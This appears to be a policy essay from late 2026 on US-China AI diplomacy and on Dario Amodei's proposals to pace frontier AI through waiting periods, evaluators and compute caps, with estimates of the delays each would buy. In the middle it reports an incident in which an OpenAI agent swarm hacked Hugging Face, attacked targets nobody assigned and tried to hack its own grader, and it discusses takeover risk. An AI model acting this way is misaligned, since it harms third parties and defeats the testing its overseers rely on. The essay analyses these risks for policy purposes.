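On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress. He also said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

In the calculation used earlier, Bessent put the chance that China races regardless at 100 percent. But he was also about to lead the American side in AI talks that followed a May summit between Trump and Xi. A post from Chinese state television had already set out what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The two sides would have to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington would have to show that any rules applied to its own companies too. The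 post also mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This was not a flat refusal, though it was far from an offer to pause.

Center for American Progress wanted the American delegation to ask outright whether China would consider ways of moderating the speed of AI development. It suggested five results to aim for:

- an emergency channel for urgent safety problems
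- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on slowing development
- a commitment to publish research on alignment and control
- a joint statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI

Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China eight days after ruling out a pause. Trump and Xi agreed at their summit later that month to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Despite its name, the dialogue isn't specifically about the kind of AI Tegmark wants to prohibit, because the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence".

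In a November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected the countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). So the think tank got its emergency channel and a forum where officials could discuss slowing down, but the officials apparently had no plan to discuss it.

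Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In public, Trump seemed more reluctant than Xi. He opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

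Xi's words are weak evidence that China would stop. He didn't offer to slow down, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favor limits on the one ahead. Chinese experts and officials also use "loss of control" to mean several different things. But Bessent claimed to know that China would refuse, even though neither government appears to have asked the other to slow down. Nobody with the power to arrange a slowdown was offering one in 2026, so in that sense it was unavailable, but that doesn't show that China would have rejected an offer.

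The other half of Amodei's claim, about capital, looks weaker after 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. After the hacking incidents in July, both companies briefly paused training until they had improved their safeguards. Investors had a great deal of money at stake but didn't prevent any of this. These interruptions were short, though. A pause lasting years would cost investors far more and meet much stronger opposition.

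The Shenzhen meeting is also relevant to whether chip controls ruin the chance of a deal. The Commerce Department tightened the controls on the Monday, and Xi still reached an agreement with Trump about military AI on the Thursday, so the controls evidently don't prevent all cooperation. But the agreement required very little of China, and Bessent described no way of checking that either side was keeping it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

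## Can the United States slow down and keep its lead?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei himself called for AI companies to limit how fast their models improve so that safety work can keep up. Under this approach, which he calls pacing, companies would keep training models and progress would still seem fast. He also claims that American developers can pace development without giving up the country's lead in AI.

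The phrase comes from an open letter that people at the leading labs and elsewhere had signed that summer. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the signers asked for the ability to slow AI down later, not for an immediate slowdown. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views by the time Smith (2026) reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon's posts.

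Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testing nonprofit METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

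The other reason is one of the hacking incidents that came to light in July. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. He asks every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

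His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

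Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to slow down together. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, had suggested an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, with narrow exemptions for sharing safety practices and coordinating delays. He thought China could wait until American companies had solved the problem among themselves.

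Amodei still thinks the pause many people wanted in 2023 "made little sense", because developers would have had no good use for the time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models provide plenty of evidence about what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

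This is a good argument about laboratory work, but his plan also requires work outside the laboratory. Governments could have worked on antitrust exemptions and ways to inspect one another's datacenters without having a capable model to study. Anthropic itself noted in June that the inspections and trust behind arms control took decades to build. A few more years would have helped with the third step even if they had done nothing for alignment research.

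### What is left of the entente

Amodei has dropped "scaling quickly", the part of the entente that his critics disliked most. He still believes that democracies must stay ahead, so he writes that pacing should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slow down by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and run alignment risks that American companies are avoiding. Even if nothing goes wrong, he argues, China will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

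According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei would protect the lead by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, cracking down on distillation, and improving security at AI companies.

The lead has a more modest purpose than it had in 2024. None of the three steps includes the entente's offer to share the benefits of AI with its supporters, and the lead is meant to allow time for caution, like the buffer in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei also now wants to approach Beijing during the competition instead of waiting until China is isolated. He doesn't seem to expect much from this. In a CBS interview after the essay, he called his position on China hawkish and, by Shultz's account, conceded only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for bioterrorism.

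Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and that American companies are clearly not taking care to prevent misalignment. The second objection is hard to answer, because one of Amodei's two reasons for writing the essay was that an American company had not taken that care.

### A law and a two-week wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on November 30, is more specific. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes a federal law with five parts:

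- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make it much longer.
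- The government paces the frontier itself. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. His June proposal covered only releases. He also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys the federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

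The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models in their research for years, often for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. A law therefore has to draw a line between those jobs and full automation, and a delay is easier to define than a list of forbidden tasks.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors apparently didn't expect either measure to cost the company much.

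### How much time would it buy?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The figure comes from the group's model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The model gives a wide range of possible dates, so Lifland reports the median delay. The effect is small because Anthropic would delay one training run but continue its research, and could apply what it learned during the delay once training began. By this estimate, the six-week delay would push back dangerous AI by only 5 to 7 percent of that time. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay, but not by much.

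A waiting period does more, because it affects every new AI model and each one helps to build the next. In the LessWrong post *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI). They explain that the delay is still fairly short because researchers keep using the best AI model already available to them, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

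*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a much stronger measure. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would verify the disclosures, and no company could use more than a fixed share of its compute to make AI more capable. The rest could go to safety research and serving customers.

| Measure | Estimate by | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
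| Pretraining delayed six weeks | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | about 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
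| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities | Larsen and Dean | about a year to an intelligence explosion |

The estimates for the waiting periods agree well, but they all use one group's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. That group expects AI to be able to replace all of a leading company's human researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. If progress were much slower than the group expects, all these estimates would change.

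Still, Amodei wanted an extra year or two. The legally required wait he proposes would add less than half a year, and the wait Anthropic has adopted would add about a month. Only the compute cap comes close to his target, and Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to put something more lasting in place.

### What the critics made of it

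Lifland calls Part 2 a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and thinks the 14-day wait is worthwhile, partly as practice. His main disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", apparently without much help from other countries. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

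Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, was much less polite. After the first essay, he compared Amodei to a driver going 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he said 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic would need six more generations of models once self-improvement took off, which would mean six 14-day waits, or 12 weeks in total.

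In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with much of what Amodei wrote. He strongly supports Amodei on liability and on letting states go further than Congress. He also accepts nearly all of what Amodei says about China, including that the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports the three chip bills that Amodei wants passed.

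Mowshowitz objects to what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic sets an example on safety and other companies match it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that its lead speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz replies that this means Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the best practices are still woefully inadequate. Amodei also concedes that the method works to some extent for a company in second place, which weakens the case for being first.

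These critics mostly saw a real concession on speed, but thought it was much too small for the danger. The new evidence had also led some people to want more than they had asked for before. In August, Mowshowitz quoted the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thought it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading lab. Irving argued that the labs were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because one lab that stopped would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was calling for a pause and saying that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months.

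People who had been more sympathetic to Anthropic changed their positions less, and some had no need to. Scott Alexander, for example, had already combined strict chip controls with support for safety rules, which is roughly Amodei's current position. Some of Anthropic's own staff were openly more alarmed than their chief executive. Drake Thomas signed the summer letter and put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at about 40 percent. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, supported Coxon's account of what AI researchers fear. He wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he still believed it was trying its best.

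Some people outside these circles thought even this much slowing was dangerous. UnHerd, a British opinion magazine, called the plan a gift to China. The measures in Part 2 are too small to help China much. The proposed waiting period would cause a delay of about five months by the longest estimate, and American models are six to nine months ahead, so the United States could adopt it and probably keep its lead. A slowdown of a year or two would be longer than that lead.

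### How large a lead does the plan need?

If China kept its present pace, the United States would need a lead of more than a year to slow down by a year and stay ahead. Amodei's rule would then allow at most six to nine months of extra time, which is less than he thinks would do the most good. In his 2025 interview with Schneider, the largest lead he could imagine was two years, all of which a two-year American slowdown would use up.

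But China might not keep going at the same speed. Because Chinese labs copy American advances, some of any American delay should reach them too. Let L be the American lead in months, S the slowdown in months, and k the share of the slowdown that passes on to China. The lead afterwards is L − (1 − k)S. The United States stays level or better as long as k is at least 1 − L/S, which gives:

| American lead | Share that must reach China if the US slows by one year | If it slows by two years |
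|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 75% |
| 9 months | 25% | 63% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% |

With a nine-month lead, a one-year slowdown is safe if it also delays Chinese labs by at least three months. That seems quite possible if they depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic says they do. Keeping the lead through a two-year slowdown looks much harder. Amodei's other measures, blocking distillation and theft, should lengthen the lead, but they would also make Chinese labs less dependent on American progress and so less likely to slow down when American labs did.

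The outlook is slightly more hopeful when measured by compute. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make AI more capable. Capping that share at 15 percent would cut the compute for this research by a factor of about four. The United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China, so if Chinese labs kept using 64 percent of theirs, American labs would still have 1.6 to 2.1 times as much for this research. They could slow down by about a year and keep a small part of their advantage in compute.

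Amodei's claim would be easiest to defend if AI were speeding up American research more than Chinese research. Suppose American and Chinese labs used to move at the same rate, and American labs now move at twice that rate and Chinese labs at one and a half times. The Americans could then slow down by a quarter without losing ground. However, METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether Chinese labs are accelerating too.

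### Who measures the lead?

Amodei's plan requires measuring the US lead, because the lead determines how far the United States can slow down. Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. It might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and that what matters is a specific gap, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from. His question was already a reasonable one about the entente, but it matters more now because a government following Amodei's rule would slow down by a different amount depending on which lead it measured.

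Embedded evaluators can't settle this, since they would work inside American companies and not inside DeepSeek. They may also have little effect on the American companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator Anthropic invites in has no such power. The law proposed in Part 2 would partly supply it.

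Measuring American progress is difficult too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that such limits would help but that companies could get around them. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest. Perplexity also doesn't reflect advances that developers make after pretraining. Audited compute figures are harder to manipulate, but an auditor would need China's permission to check the figures there.

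### What if China catches up?

Under Amodei's rule, the United States can slow down less as its lead shrinks, and not at all once China has caught up. American developers would therefore have to hurry most when the two countries were closest, which is also when a race is most likely to make both careless. Suppose the lead fell to three months just as evaluators found another swarm like OpenAI's, and fixing it would take six months. The rule would permit only three months of delay. Anthropic's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely might require more, so a company that meant to keep both commitments would have to decide in advance which took priority.

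Bauschard sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his expectation that it would obey the Chinese government. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei considers both possibilities, but they support different policies. An American lead could protect democracies from Chinese AI that obeys its government. If that AI would escape control, the United States needs China to slow down too, or needs defenses good enough to stop an AI that nobody controls. Amodei thinks well-built AI will be among the best defenses against carelessly built AI, but he would be relying on it to work the first time.

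A large lead could also provoke an attack, as Amadori feared. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

Lifland instead wants the United States to start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, which is close to Amodei's whole plan.

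If the United States tried Lifland's order first and China kept going during four months of unsuccessful talks, the United States would lose about half of its lead, but it would find out whether China was willing to stop. Smith argues that making China properly afraid of AI is one of the things missing from the discussion. Chinese leaders have more reason to believe a warning from a country that has put its own lead at risk.
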